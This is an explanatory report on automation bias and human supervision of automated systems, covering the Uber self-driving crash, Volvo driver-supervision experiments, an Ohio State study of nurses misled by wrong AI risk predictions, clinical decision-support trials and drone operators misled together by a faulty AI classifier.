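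In *Moral Crumple Zones*, Elish (2019) named this pattern, drawing on several well-known accidents involving automation and the news coverage of them. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver, the nearest human operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and its reputation. A summary of her work by the ethnography organisation EPIC adds that this can happen accidentally or intentionally. *The Observer*'s technology column, republished by Memex as *This morning's Observer column*, applied the idea to Vasquez and to the operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, and explained it as blaming a person who had limited control over the system.

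The idea fits the legal outcome better than it fits the official investigation. The NTSB listed Vasquez first in its statement of cause, but it directed most of its criticism at Uber and all its recommendations at organisations. It also wrote that people are consistently very poor at monitoring automation for failures. If Uber could have known this, it was unreasonable to rely mainly on one person's attention to prevent a collision, and punishing that person does little to correct the design.

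There is a serious objection to treating Vasquez mainly as a scapegoat. She had working brakes and a clear view, her job was to watch the road, and Uber had banned phone use. "Limited control" better describes an operator who pays attention and still cannot understand what the machine is doing. Vasquez and Uber can both be responsible, since she chose to look away and Uber chose to rely on its operator not doing so. It is harder to say whether an attentive operator would have been as dependable a safeguard as Uber assumed.

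### Drivers who saw the obstacle and still hit it

*Automation Expectation Mismatch* (Victor et al., 2018) describes experiments in which Volvo's safety researchers tested attentive drivers. The participants were 106 Volvo employees who did not work on developing automated driving, and they took turns supervising an XC90 that appeared to drive itself on a Swedish test track. Each followed another car for about 30 minutes at up to 70 km/h, and the automation performed almost perfectly. Then the car in front swerved, revealing either an inflatable car or a full rubbish bag in the lane about three seconds ahead.

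| Drivers | Instructions | Reminders during the drive | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | Brief and general | None | The car braked by itself; 6 drivers steered |
| 16 | Written manual on the car's limits | To watch the road | 5 hit the obstacle |
| 30 | Classroom training on the car's limits | To watch the road | 7 hit the obstacle |
| 30 | Classroom training on the car's limits | To watch the road and hold the wheel | 9 hit the obstacle |

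Without reminders, the first group behaved rather like Vasquez. More than a third of them looked away from the road for over eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. Reminders made drivers much more attentive, but 21 of the 76 who received them (28 percent) still hit an obstacle that the car did not brake for. Those with classroom training had learned that the car could not detect objects in the road and that they would have to brake or steer.

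Most of the drivers who crashed were looking ahead. All five in the second group watched the road throughout the last five seconds. In the trained groups, about six of the 16 who crashed glanced away during that time, so distraction may have contributed in some cases. Requiring drivers to hold the wheel did not help either. Of the drivers with that requirement, 30 percent crashed, compared with 26 percent of the others, a difference well within chance.

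Many of the drivers said they had thought the car would brake or steer, or had realised too late that it would not. Pipkorn, Victor and colleagues (2021) reanalysed the same 76 drives frame by frame in *Driver conflict response during supervised automation* and found that drivers who crashed generally reacted later at every step, from the first look of surprise to steering and braking. Some never touched the wheel. Only drivers who reported high trust in the automation crashed, but they rated their trust after the event, so the outcome may have influenced their answers.

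An earlier failure did not prepare them for the obstacle either. Fifteen minutes before it appeared, the car in the second group had drifted slowly into the next lane, and six of the 16 drivers let it drift. This should have shown the drivers that the automation could fail. Either they did not connect a steering fault with a failure to detect obstacles, or 15 minutes of smooth driving restored their trust.

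The 28 percent figure should not be taken as a crash rate for real roads. The track had no other traffic, researchers sat in the car, and some drivers guessed that hitting the target would be harmless. With only 76 participants, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 19 to 39 percent. No comparison group met the obstacle while driving manually, so the experiments cannot show how many crashes the automation caused. They do show that a sizeable minority of drivers crashed even though they were watching the road and knew the rules.

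### Warnings in cars that drivers supervise

Engineers class the driver assistance in many ordinary cars, such as Ford's BlueCruise and Tesla's supervised self-driving software, as Level 2 automation on a road-vehicle scale separate from EASA's. The NTSB had already found driver inattention and overreliance on automation among the causes of Level 2 crashes in Williston, Florida, in 2016 and Culver City, California, in January 2018. After the Williston crash, it asked six manufacturers to develop better ways to detect and alert disengaged drivers, and most replied with plans.

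Unlike the Volvo experiments, the simulator study *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* compared supervising automation with driving manually. Drivers began to respond to hazards significantly later when they supervised the automation, which left less time before a possible collision. When they drove manually, most acted before a hazard had fully developed. The wider evidence on attention is less consistent. Some studies found that drivers glanced away from the road much more often under automation and others did not, so Vasta and Biondi (2025) set out to combine the existing studies in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*.

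Manufacturers can monitor a driver's hands with a steering-wheel sensor or the driver's eyes with a camera. European rules, as Pipkorn and colleagues described them, required a visual warning after 15 seconds without hands on the wheel and an added sound after 30, while most US states did not specifically prohibit hands-off driving. A camera is an improvement because it can detect someone looking down at a phone, as Vasquez was. But neither method can detect that a driver watching an obstacle is waiting for the car to brake.

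A warning about the obstacle itself works much better. In related experiments, when a more highly automated car alerted its driver to take over before the same kind of event, nobody crashed. The car could give this alert only because it had detected that it was approaching a situation it could not handle, whereas the Uber software did not detect the danger until 1.2 seconds before impact. Better reminders can reduce distraction, but preventing crashes like the one in Tempe also requires the car to detect early when its software is uncertain, or to have a separate system that can brake.

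### Does more automation make failures harder to recover from?

The Uber car handled all four stages of driving and left Vasquez with almost nothing to do until it failed. The lumberjack effect predicts this kind of trouble. The main statistical evidence for the effect is a meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues (2014) of 18 experiments from fields such as aviation and process control, each of which compared at least two degrees of automation. The researchers counted a system as more automated if it took over later stages of the work or did more within a stage.

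They ranked the systems in each experiment by degree of automation and calculated how closely performance followed the ranking. Their measure, Kendall's tau, is +1 if scores rise with every increase in automation, −1 if they fall with every increase, and near 0 if there is no consistent pattern. The average for routine performance was +0.51, so more automation clearly helped while it worked. Performance after the automation broke down completely tended to fall as automation increased, with an average of −0.34, and so did situation awareness, with an average of −0.29.

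The damage seemed most likely to appear when automation moved from analysing information to selecting an action. When a system only highlights a possible collision, the operator stays involved because they still have to work out a response, which they no longer need to do if the system also picks one. The National Academies committee made a similar distinction when it favoured AI that helps people understand events.

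But the evidence about failures is weaker than the evidence about routine work. Only about half of the experiments tested a complete breakdown, and their results ranged from a strong decline to no effect. The researchers also used a one-sided test, which looks for an effect only in the predicted direction. With a two-sided test, the decline after failure would have narrowly missed the usual 5 percent threshold for statistical significance.

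Jamieson and Skraaning challenged the general claim with experiments in full simulators of nuclear control rooms, where they did not find the expected trade-off between routine performance and recovery. In a published exchange with David Kaber, who had helped to develop scales of automation, they questioned whether general rules about levels of automation can predict performance in a complex workplace. They share the sociologist Charles Perrow's view that complex technological systems differ in kind from simple ones, so studying simple systems cannot show how complex ones will behave. They argue that researchers should instead study complex workplaces directly and draw design principles from what they find.

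This is a good reason not to apply an average from laboratory tasks to a control room, but it also limits what the control room results can show. If complex systems are so hard to predict, a finding from nuclear plants may not hold for hospitals or cars. Failing to detect an effect is also weaker evidence than showing there is none, particularly in full simulators, where researchers can usually study only a few professional crews.

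Both sets of results could be right if recovery depends on what the operator still has to work with after the automation fails. A control room crew has several trained people, written procedures and many instruments, some of which do not depend on the failed system. Plant faults often develop over minutes. A laboratory participant typically works alone on a simplified task, with fewer ways to discover an error. Vasquez was also alone, and even an attentive driver would have had only two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and react.

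Whether operators are alerted to a failure may matter as much as the degree of automation. Researchers could separate these explanations by giving the same crews the same failure and varying only two things: whether the crews have an alarm and an independent instrument, and how many stages the machine performs. Until they do, the lumberjack effect is best treated as a serious risk for lone operators with little time and an open question for well-staffed control rooms.

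## Nurses and an AI warning tool: how wrong predictions undo good judgment

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods tested a hospital tool at Ohio State University that did far less than the Uber car, which drove itself while its operator watched. The tool displayed how likely a patient was to need emergency care, and the nurse decided how worried to be. It would be Level 1 on EASA's scale for aviation, which means the user keeps full authority. Even so, when its predictions were badly wrong, people who used it did much worse at judging patients than they did without AI.

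### Ten patients and four displays

In *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Morey, Rayo and Woods (the same Woods who studied automation surprises in cockpits) describe an experiment with 450 nursing students, most of them undergraduates, and 12 licensed nurses. Each participant reviewed ten historical cases from intensive care, as if monitoring the patients remotely, and rated their concern about each one on a scale up to 10. Good judgment meant high concern for emergency patients and low concern for the others.

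Every display included the patient's demographic details, vital signs and laboratory results, according to Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025). The researchers varied what the AI added:

- nothing
- a prediction, shown as a percentage and a solid red bar, of how likely the patient was to need emergency care soon
- annotations that highlighted the data relevant to the patient's condition
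- both the prediction and the annotations

Neither the nurses nor the algorithm did better on every case. The algorithm performed poorly on some patients whom participants assessed easily without AI, so each could in principle have compensated for the other's errors.

Participants performed 53 to 67 percent better with AI than without it when its predictions were most accurate, and 96 to 120 percent worse when they were most misleading. With the most misleading predictions, they mistook emergencies for non-emergencies and vice versa, even in routine cases that gave them no trouble when they worked alone. These figures come from the two extremes of the algorithm's performance, so they do not describe its effect on a typical patient.

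### What a loss of more than 100 percent means

The researchers expressed the change in concern that the AI caused as a percentage of how well participants without AI separated the two kinds of patient. A loss can therefore exceed 100 percent, which would be impossible if they had counted correct answers.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that participants without AI rate their concern at an average of 7 for emergency patients and 3 for stable patients, a gap of 4 points. A gain of 60 percent means that the AI moved a rating 2.4 points in the right direction. A loss of 100 percent means that it moved a rating 4 points in the wrong direction, so an emergency patient gets a 3, the same as a stable patient. A loss of 120 percent is a shift of 4.8 points, which gives the emergency patient a 2.2, lower than participants without AI would rate a stable patient.

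So the worst predictions reversed the distinction participants otherwise drew between the patients. The percentages are not rates of missed emergencies, though, and do not mean that deaths doubled.

The imbalance between gains and losses may be partly due to the rating scale. A participant who rates an emergency patient at 7 can raise the rating by only 3 points but lower it by 6 or 7. The algorithm also did badly on some patients whom people found easy to assess, so good judgments had plenty of room to get worse.

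### Why the annotations did not help

Annotations highlighting the data behind a prediction made no significant difference, even when those data did not support it. Showing people the evidence is a popular remedy for overreliance because a nurse who can see which data matter should notice when the prediction doesn't fit them. Rayo told Ohio State University that the red bar had "roundly overwhelmed" whatever effect the annotations had.

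One likely reason is that the bar gave participants a finished answer, while the annotations gave them evidence they still had to combine. Participants may have anchored on that answer, as people did in earlier experiments on automation.

The annotations were also a poor check on the prediction because the AI supplied both. Annotations shown without the prediction had a similar but weaker effect, helping nurses when the AI did well and hurting them when it did badly. The officers of the *Royal Majesty* had the same problem when they compared a paper chart with a radar map that relied on the same receiver. The unmarked vital signs and laboratory results, which were on the screen throughout, would have been a better check.

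Morey, Rayo and Woods attribute the results to a change in how participants assessed the patients, not to a lack of effort or a conscious decision to defer to the machine. Their follow-on analyses suggested that participants could not reliably recognise when a prediction was right or wrong.

The annotations are the best evidence for this view. A highlighted heart rate gives participants no verdict to copy, yet annotations alone shifted their ratings in both directions. The annotations must have changed what participants noticed or how much weight they gave it. The prediction is weaker evidence, because participants whose ratings followed the red bar could have been persuaded by it or could have just copied it.

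A hospital's reminder to nurses that they are responsible for the decision might help if they were leaving it to the tool. It would do little for a nurse who saw "low risk" on the screen, looked at a slowly rising heart rate and believed it was harmless. Volvo's drivers had a similar problem when they watched an obstacle approach and still expected the car to brake.

### How far the result applies to working clinicians

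Most of the participants were students, who joined through a course activity. The analysis took account of differences in clinical experience, but 12 licensed nurses are too few to establish how well working nurses resist a bad prediction. The researchers built the tool for the experiment, modelling it on products in use. Participants judged records of past patients and could not walk to a bedside, ask a colleague or wait for the next reading. Nurses on a real ward have those chances to catch an error, although they are also interrupted more often.

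Rayo argues that the number of participants gives the team high confidence, since most of the laboratory's projects have only 20 to 30. A large group guards against chance differences between people, but it cannot make up for the small number of patients or the use of a single tool.

Experiments with qualified doctors suggest that inexperience is only part of the explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes a study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 79.7 to 19.8 percent among inexperienced readers and from 82.3 to 45.5 percent among very experienced ones.

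Training in AI does not remove the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All could choose to consult ChatGPT's advice on six written cases. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. Those doctors scored 14 percentage points lower on diagnostic reasoning than the others, after adjustment. This is an average over all six cases, so the loss on the three with faulty advice would be about 28 points if the other three were unaffected. The trial had no group without AI, so it measures the harm of bad advice compared with good advice, not with no advice.

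### How the average can improve while judgment collapses

Suppose a nurse working alone misses 20 percent of emergencies. The hospital then installs an AI that wrongly rates 30 percent of emergencies as low risk. With the tool, the nurse misses 5 percent of emergencies when the AI is right and 50 percent when it is wrong. The overall miss rate is:

0.70 × 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.50 = 0.035 + 0.150 = 0.185, or 18.5 percent.

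With the tool, the nurse misses slightly fewer emergencies overall, 185 out of 1,000 instead of 200. But on the 300 that the AI gets wrong, misses rise from 60 to 150, assuming that the nurse alone did equally well on all kinds of case. Those 300 emergencies now account for about four-fifths of the nurse's misses. That increase is larger if the 300 include patients the nurse would have found easy, as in the Ohio State experiment.

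The result also depends heavily on how often the AI is wrong. The table keeps the nurse's two miss rates the same and changes only the AI's.

| Emergencies the AI gets wrong | Missed when the AI is right | Missed when the AI is wrong | Total missed per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | – | – | 200 |
| 10 percent | 45 | 50 | 95 |
| 30 percent | 35 | 150 | 185 |
| 40 percent | 30 | 200 | 230 |

The benefit disappears when the AI is wrong on one emergency in three. A tool could reach that error rate when a hospital moves it to a ward with different patients, and each score would still look normal. Several nurses who use the same tool may also misjudge the same patient.

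A common argument for AI as a safety net gives a much lower figure. *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking* (Radpour, 2026) imagines a laboratory worker who spots 80 percent of hazards and an AI that spots 70 percent. Multiplying their miss rates gives 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.06, so 6 percent of hazards get past both.

That multiplication assumes that the nurse's errors are independent of the AI's, but they are not. The nurse misses 50 percent of the emergencies that the AI gets wrong, not 20 percent, so both fail on 0.30 × 0.50 = 15 percent of emergencies. This accounts for 9 points of the 12.5-point gap between 6 and 18.5 percent. The other 3.5 points arise because the calculation also assumes that the nurse acts on every correct warning, when the nurse overlooks a few.

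Radpour acknowledges both problems and calls correlated errors the most dangerous case, but holds that an AI's errors remain largely uncorrelated with human lapses when it only advises or audits. The Ohio State tool only advised, yet its mistakes led people to make the same ones. Independent errors are more plausible when the person decides before seeing the AI's output, because the AI cannot have influenced that decision, though the person can still abandon it afterwards.

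Radpour mainly criticizes a benchmark whose creators judged AI models unsafe for laboratories because the models identified fewer than 70 percent of hazards. The criticism is sound on this point, because an AI's score alone doesn't show whether people will be safer using it. A careful person can be safer with a weak AI, and even a strong AI can make a person perform worse on the cases where it fails.

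### What 106 experiments found on average

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the best-known attempt to measure whether people and AI do better together. They combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, each of which measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. They compared results using Hedges' g, the difference between two average scores in standard deviations, which measure how widely individual scores spread.

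People with AI did considerably better than people alone (g = 0.64), but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23). Judging only by performance, it would usually have been better to let the stronger of the two work without the other.

The shortfall was concentrated in tasks where people chose between fixed options, which is what a nurse does when sorting patients by urgency. It also depended on who was stronger. When people outperformed the AI, the combination beat both (g = 0.46), and when the AI outperformed people, the combination fell short of the AI (g = −0.54). One set of experiments used the same interface for several tasks:

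| Task | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% correct | 73% correct | 69% correct |
| Classifying images of birds | 81% correct | 73% correct | 90% correct |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. The nursing experiment complicates this explanation. Participants working alone did better than the algorithm on some patients, yet they followed its predictions on those same patients. A person can evidently be better than the algorithm at a particular case without recognising that the algorithm is weak there.

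The meta-analysis cannot confirm or refute the collapse that the Ohio State team found, because an experiment's average mixes cases where the AI was right with cases where it was wrong. The two findings can both be true, as in the arithmetic above. The averages are also a poor guide to any single product, because nearly all the variation in the results reflected real differences between experiments, not chance. In more than 95 percent of the systems, a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, and only three experiments divided the task between people and AI in advance.

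Newer AI has not removed the shortfall. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, used AI agents to find, screen and analyse 420 papers on generative AI, almost none of which had been in the earlier review. People working with AI again did better than people alone (g = 0.53) but worse than the better of people alone or AI alone (g = −0.35), although the second figure rests on only 54 experiments. Combinations did better when people and AI divided the work, but that comparison was exploratory, and those experiments may have differed in other ways.

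### Explanations can make wrong advice more convincing

The two meta-analyses appear to disagree about explanations. In the 2024 review, explaining the AI's advice made no significant difference to performance. In the 2026 update by Vaccaro and colleagues, people gained more from AI when its advice came with an explanation. An average gain can come from accepting more good advice, rejecting more bad advice, or both. Only rejecting more bad advice would protect a nurse against a misleading prediction.

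Studies that measure responses to correct and wrong advice separately mostly find that explanations lead people to follow more of the correct advice but don't help them reject the wrong advice. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), written explanations raised the share of correct advice that people followed from 69.9 to 74.6 percent. People rejected wrong advice 40.0 percent of the time without explanations and 37.7 percent with them, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

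The format of an explanation also matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026), 101 American radiologists diagnosed 20 difficult cases, some alone and others with advice from GPT-4 in one of three formats. Step-by-step reasoning raised accuracy by 12.2 percentage points over working alone. A bare diagnosis or a ranked list of five possible ones brought no clear improvement. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, radiologists adopted it 63 to 80 percent of the time.

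Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors catch the model's errors, but their breakdown gives little support for this. When both the diagnosis and its explanation were wrong, radiologists followed the advice 30.4 percent of the time with the reasoning and 30.6 percent with the diagnosis alone. GPT-4 was right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80 percent of cases against 75), but the reasoning still had an advantage after the researchers adjusted for whether the model was correct. It therefore probably helped, but more by making good advice persuasive than by exposing bad advice.

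References can be even more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) had 46 physicians answer dermatology questions, then showed them an AI's answers with sources and let them revise their own. Accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. The physicians corrected 110 wrong answers and gave up 23 right ones, so the tool was clearly useful for most of them.

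When a physician was right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept their own answer 92 percent of the time (23 of 25) if they thought none of the sources supported the AI's answer, but only 34.8 percent of the time (8 of 23) if at least one source seemed to support it. The numbers are small, and the researchers did not assign the support at random, so the wrong answers with plausible sources may also have been harder to reject for other reasons. Still, many of these physicians dropped a correct answer they had committed to before seeing the AI's. Deciding first gives a person something to compare with the advice, but it doesn't ensure that they choose the right answer.

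Showing people how reliable each piece of advice is looks more promising than giving them reasons to accept it. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial of 72 AI-trained physicians who could consult ChatGPT on six cases, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the physicians also saw the model's general accuracy and, for each case, a traffic light based on ratings from three AI models from different families. They scored 7.6 percentage points higher than the others, with a plausible range of about 1 to 14 points.

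Unlike the annotations in the nursing experiment, the traffic light did not come from the system that gave the advice. The separation is incomplete, though, because models trained on similar material can make the same mistakes, and a green light on a shared mistake would falsely confirm it. The trial also tested the general accuracy figure and the traffic light together, so it cannot show which of them helped.

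### Clinics where AI support reduced errors

Results from working clinics look much better than the laboratory findings would suggest. Penda Health, a chain of primary care clinics in Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult, built on an OpenAI model. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) compared clinicians with and without the tool over 39,849 visits. Independent physicians who reviewed the records found 16 percent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 percent fewer treatment errors among clinicians who had it. Patients in the two groups reported similar recoveries. Staff of Penda and OpenAI ran the study.

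AI Consult works in almost the opposite order to the Ohio State display. The software reviews a history, diagnosis or prescription only after the clinician has entered it. It then shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell that the clinician may open, or a red alert that the clinician must read before continuing. The clinician therefore forms a judgment before the AI comments on it, at least until the first alert of the visit.

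A randomised trial in the same chain had more modest results. Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, assigned 103 clinicians to work with or without AI Consult in 2025 and followed more than 9,000 patients for 14 days. Reviewers were more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate when the clinician had the tool. Treatment failed for 2.2 percent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 percent in the other. After adjustment for clinic and clinician, the estimate favoured the tool, but the difference was not statistically significant, so the trial did not show whether better records lead to healthier patients.

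The trial's results may also partly explain why the tool did no visible harm. Experts reviewed 1,000 red alerts and judged only about 4 percent unsafe or inappropriate to any degree. An AI that is wrong that rarely can reduce errors overall even when people handle its mistakes badly. With the miss rates in the nurse example, an AI that was wrong on 4 percent of emergencies would lower the overall miss rate from 20 percent to about 7 percent. Clinicians in the trial tended to rely on the alerts too little, fully following the advice in only 19.5 percent of cases and ignoring it in 23.2 percent.

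However, a review of red alerts covers only cases where the tool issued a warning. It cannot measure how often the tool shows a green tick beside a wrong diagnosis, the equivalent of a misleading "low risk" score, or whether that tick stops a clinician from thinking again. The clinic findings do not contradict the nursing experiment, because the Kenyan studies measured the overall effect of a tool whose warnings were usually sound, while the Ohio State team measured what happens when a tool is wrong.

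Evidence on warning systems for hospital patients, which most resemble the tool in the experiment, is less settled. Columbia University's *Nurses and AI Collaborate to Save Lives* describes a trial of more than 60,000 patients in which a system called CONCERN reduced the risk of death by over 35 percent. CONCERN looks for patterns in nurses' notes and measurements, which can change when a nurse grows worried, before the patient's vital signs change. It therefore passes on a nurse's judgment that might otherwise go unheard, rather than adding a separate one that could override it.

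Other trials have not produced a similar benefit. *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* (Yin, Li and colleagues, 2026) combined randomised trials of several kinds of monitoring and accounted for a published correction to the CONCERN trial. For systems that predict deterioration with a statistical or machine-learning model, the estimated odds of death were 1.22 times those under standard care, with a plausible range from 0.61 to 2.31. This range is compatible with a large benefit, a large harm or no effect, and the reviewers rated their confidence in the estimate as very low. They note that results may depend on how a system presents its alerts and who responds to them, as well as on the algorithm.

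### Joint testing

A hospital that wants to know how its nurses will cope with a tool's mistakes has to watch them do it. Joint testing measures people and AI working together on cases where the AI does well, moderately and badly. The Ohio State laboratory began developing its version, Joint Activity Testing, in 2020, and Morey and Rayo, in *Joint Activity Testing (JAT)*, explain that it tracks how the team performs as the challenge increases, so that testers can anticipate situations they did not try. The nursing experiment is an example of the method, which runs roughly as follows:

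1. Recruit people like those who will use the tool, and give them the display they will actually see.
2. Collect cases with known outcomes and run the AI on them, then choose some that it handles well, some moderately and some badly.
3. Have people assess the cases with and without the AI, and with each version of the display under consideration.
4. Report the results separately for each level of AI performance, because an average could hide a collapse on the worst cases.
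5. Use the failures to redesign the display or the work around it, so that people can recognise AI errors and recover from them, and test again.

The last step is to make sure that the people who work with the tool can cope with failures nobody foresaw. In AI Frontiers, Morey, Rayo and Woods warn that correcting the errors a test uncovers is not enough, because no test covers every situation and patches can introduce new faults.

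Testers have to include many more AI errors than a ward would see in order to have enough to study. To estimate the effect in practice, they must weight the results by how often the AI is really wrong, as in the nurse example. The extra errors may also make participants more suspicious than nurses who have seen the tool succeed for months, so the test may underestimate the danger. The mammography researchers addressed this by starting with ten correct suggestions.

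The test can inform a hospital's decision, but no result is an automatic pass or fail. A hospital might accept a large loss on errors that occur once in 10,000 patients but reject a smaller loss on errors that occur every night. The decision also depends on how serious the errors are and whether anything else would catch them.

The main drawback of a joint test is the time and money it takes. Software can score an algorithm on thousands of stored cases without involving a nurse. A joint test needs clinicians' time, carefully chosen cases, a working display and someone who can analyse the results, and designers must repeat much of this work after a major redesign. The Ohio State experiment took 462 people to produce about 4,600 assessments of just ten patients. Morey, Rayo and Woods concede that the method is slow and expensive and requires considerable expertise. They are developing software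 and a simplified guide so that designers can run such tests early, while a tool is still cheap to change.

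## Drone operators misled together in virtual reality

People often guard against one person's mistake by taking a vote, but this works badly if all the voters get the same wrong advice. Baker, Hinton and colleagues (2025) studied this problem in *Human-AI Teaming Under Deception*, using a simulated drone and an AI that sometimes misidentified what was on the ground. When the AI was wrong, the majority vote of eight operators was right only 42.6 percent of the time, worse than a coin toss.

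### The task and the AI's errors

Seventeen people with an average age of 24 wore virtual reality headsets and watched a landscape pass beneath a drone. About every ten seconds they reached an object and had 2.5 seconds to decide whether it was a target. An aiming mark over the object showed the AI's classification, red for a target and blue for anything else. Participants knew that the AI was imperfect and that the final decision was theirs. After each answer they rated their confidence from 0 to 100. A cap of 32 electrodes recorded their brain activity. Each person judged about 300 objects, half in daylight and half in dim light that made them harder to recognise.

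On some trials the software simply showed the wrong colour, with no sign that it had failed. The researchers call this "deception". The paper does not give the AI's error rate, but its accuracy figures imply that the AI was wrong on about one object in six in dim light, or roughly 25 of 150. Nobody did the task without AI, so the experiment compares good advice with bad advice and cannot show how well the operators would have done alone.

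Each participant also took the test alone, and the researchers later combined their answers into every possible team, including 24,310 teams of eight. In dim light, the average person was right 84.5 percent of the time overall but only 43.5 percent of the time when the AI was wrong. The table shows several ways of turning eight people's answers into one decision.

| How the team of eight decided | Correct when the AI was wrong | Correct on all trials |
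|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | 42.6% | 89.4% |
| Votes weighted by stated confidence | 54.4% | 91.1% |
| Brain signals only | 68.3% | 91.4% |
| Stated confidence and brain signals | 63.2% | 93.3% |

When the AI was right, increasing the team from two people to eight raised the accuracy of a majority vote from 91.7 to 99.0 percent. When the AI was wrong, the same increase lowered accuracy from 46.5 to 42.6 percent.

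### Why a vote usually helps and how one adviser can reverse it

Mathematicians have studied group votes since the eighteenth century, and *Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann, 2021) surveys the results. According to *The hybrid confirmation tree* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026), a majority vote between two options improves on a single person's judgment if each voter is right more often than chance and the voters' errors are not highly correlated. Individual mistakes then tend to cancel out.

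Take three operators who are each right 80 percent of the time and err independently. The majority is right if all three are right or if exactly two are:

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896, or 89.6 percent.

Now suppose that on one particular case the AI gives wrong advice, which pulls each operator down to 30 percent. They otherwise still err independently. The same formula gives:

0.3³ + 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 = 0.027 + 0.189 = 0.216, or 21.6 percent.

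A single operator would be right 30 percent of the time, so the vote has made things worse. Voting favors whichever answer most operators lean towards, and the AI has led most of them towards the wrong one. Adding more operators makes the group even more likely to be wrong.

| Operators voting | Each right 80% of the time | Each right 30% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80.0% | 30.0% |
| 3 | 89.6% | 21.6% |
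| 5 | 94.2% | 16.3% |
| 9 | 98.0% | 9.9% |

An organisation that tests its operators one at a time could easily miss that the AI misleads them together. Suppose the AI is wrong on 20 percent of cases, and operators who see its advice are right 92.5 percent of the time when the AI is right and 30 percent when it is wrong. Each operator still scores 80 percent overall, as before. But a majority vote of three now scores 83.0 percent, rather than the 89.6 percent it would score if their mistakes were independent, because the mistakes tend to fall on the same cases. With nine operators the score falls to 82.0 percent, and with very many it approaches 80 percent, the AI's own accuracy, since the group is wrong whenever the AI is wrong. *Odds Law* (2026) proves that as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of situations in which its members are more likely to be wrong than right.

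The drone data follow this pattern. If eight people were each right 84.5 percent of the time and made mistakes independently, their majority vote would be right about 98.6 percent of the time, but the simulated teams were right only 89.4 percent of the time. About nine-tenths of the teams' mistakes were on the one-sixth of objects that the AI had marked wrongly.

Dietrich and List argue in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence* that members of juries and expert panels often don't judge independently, because they have more in common than the facts they are judging. Measurements in *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) support this. Three people who labelled the same image were all wrong 39 times as often as they would have been if their errors were independent, and three forecasters were all wrong 2.7 times as often. The 89.6 percent figure is therefore optimistic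 for three real operators, even with no AI to mislead them.

### Would real teammates catch the error?

Teammates who talk to each other might notice a wrong mark that each would accept alone, and a simulated vote cannot capture this. Older experiments with real pairs are discouraging, though. In the NASA-funded study *Automation: Decision Aid or Decision Maker?*, Linda Skitka had 144 students run a simulated flight task, 48 alone and the rest in pairs. The participants knew that their gauges and map were always accurate, but on average they followed 3.25 of the six wrong instructions that an automated aid gave them. Having a second crew member made no significant difference, and telling people that they must check every instruction did not clearly help either. Teaching them about automation bias did reduce errors, to an average of 2.59 from 3.84 with ordinary training.

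A second person can also make the first less careful. In *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018), people who shared the job of checking an automated system made fewer checks and found 25 percent fewer failures than people working alone. Even combined, the partners did no better than one person. Teams did outperform individuals when each partner expected feedback on their own performance, which suggests that the other partners had been leaving the work to each other. In the drone experiment, by contrast, nobody had a teammate to rely on, and the shared advice alone misled the operators.

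### Why confidence stops being a warning

Teams often give more weight to the member who sounds surest, and a supervisor may review only low-confidence decisions. Both practices assume that people feel less sure when they are wrong. That assumption can fail if an AI's advice makes a person both more confident and less accurate.

In an invented example, one operator has the right answer with a confidence of 90, and two have the wrong answer with a confidence of 40 each. A vote weighted by confidence favors the right answer by 90 to 80. If a wrong mark from the AI raises the two mistaken operators' confidence to 75 each, the wrong answer wins by 150 to 90. A supervisor who checks every answer with a confidence below 50 would have reviewed two of the three answers before the AI's mark, but none after it.

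When the AI was wrong in the drone experiment, operators' confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. The correlation between the two was only 0.158, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Operators who reported very high confidence were right about 58 percent of the time, compared with about 31 percent for those who reported very low confidence. Weighting votes by confidence improved the team's accuracy by about 12 points. Because confidence was still somewhat informative, "metacognitive collapse", Baker and colleagues' term for people losing the ability to judge their own judgments, is too strong.

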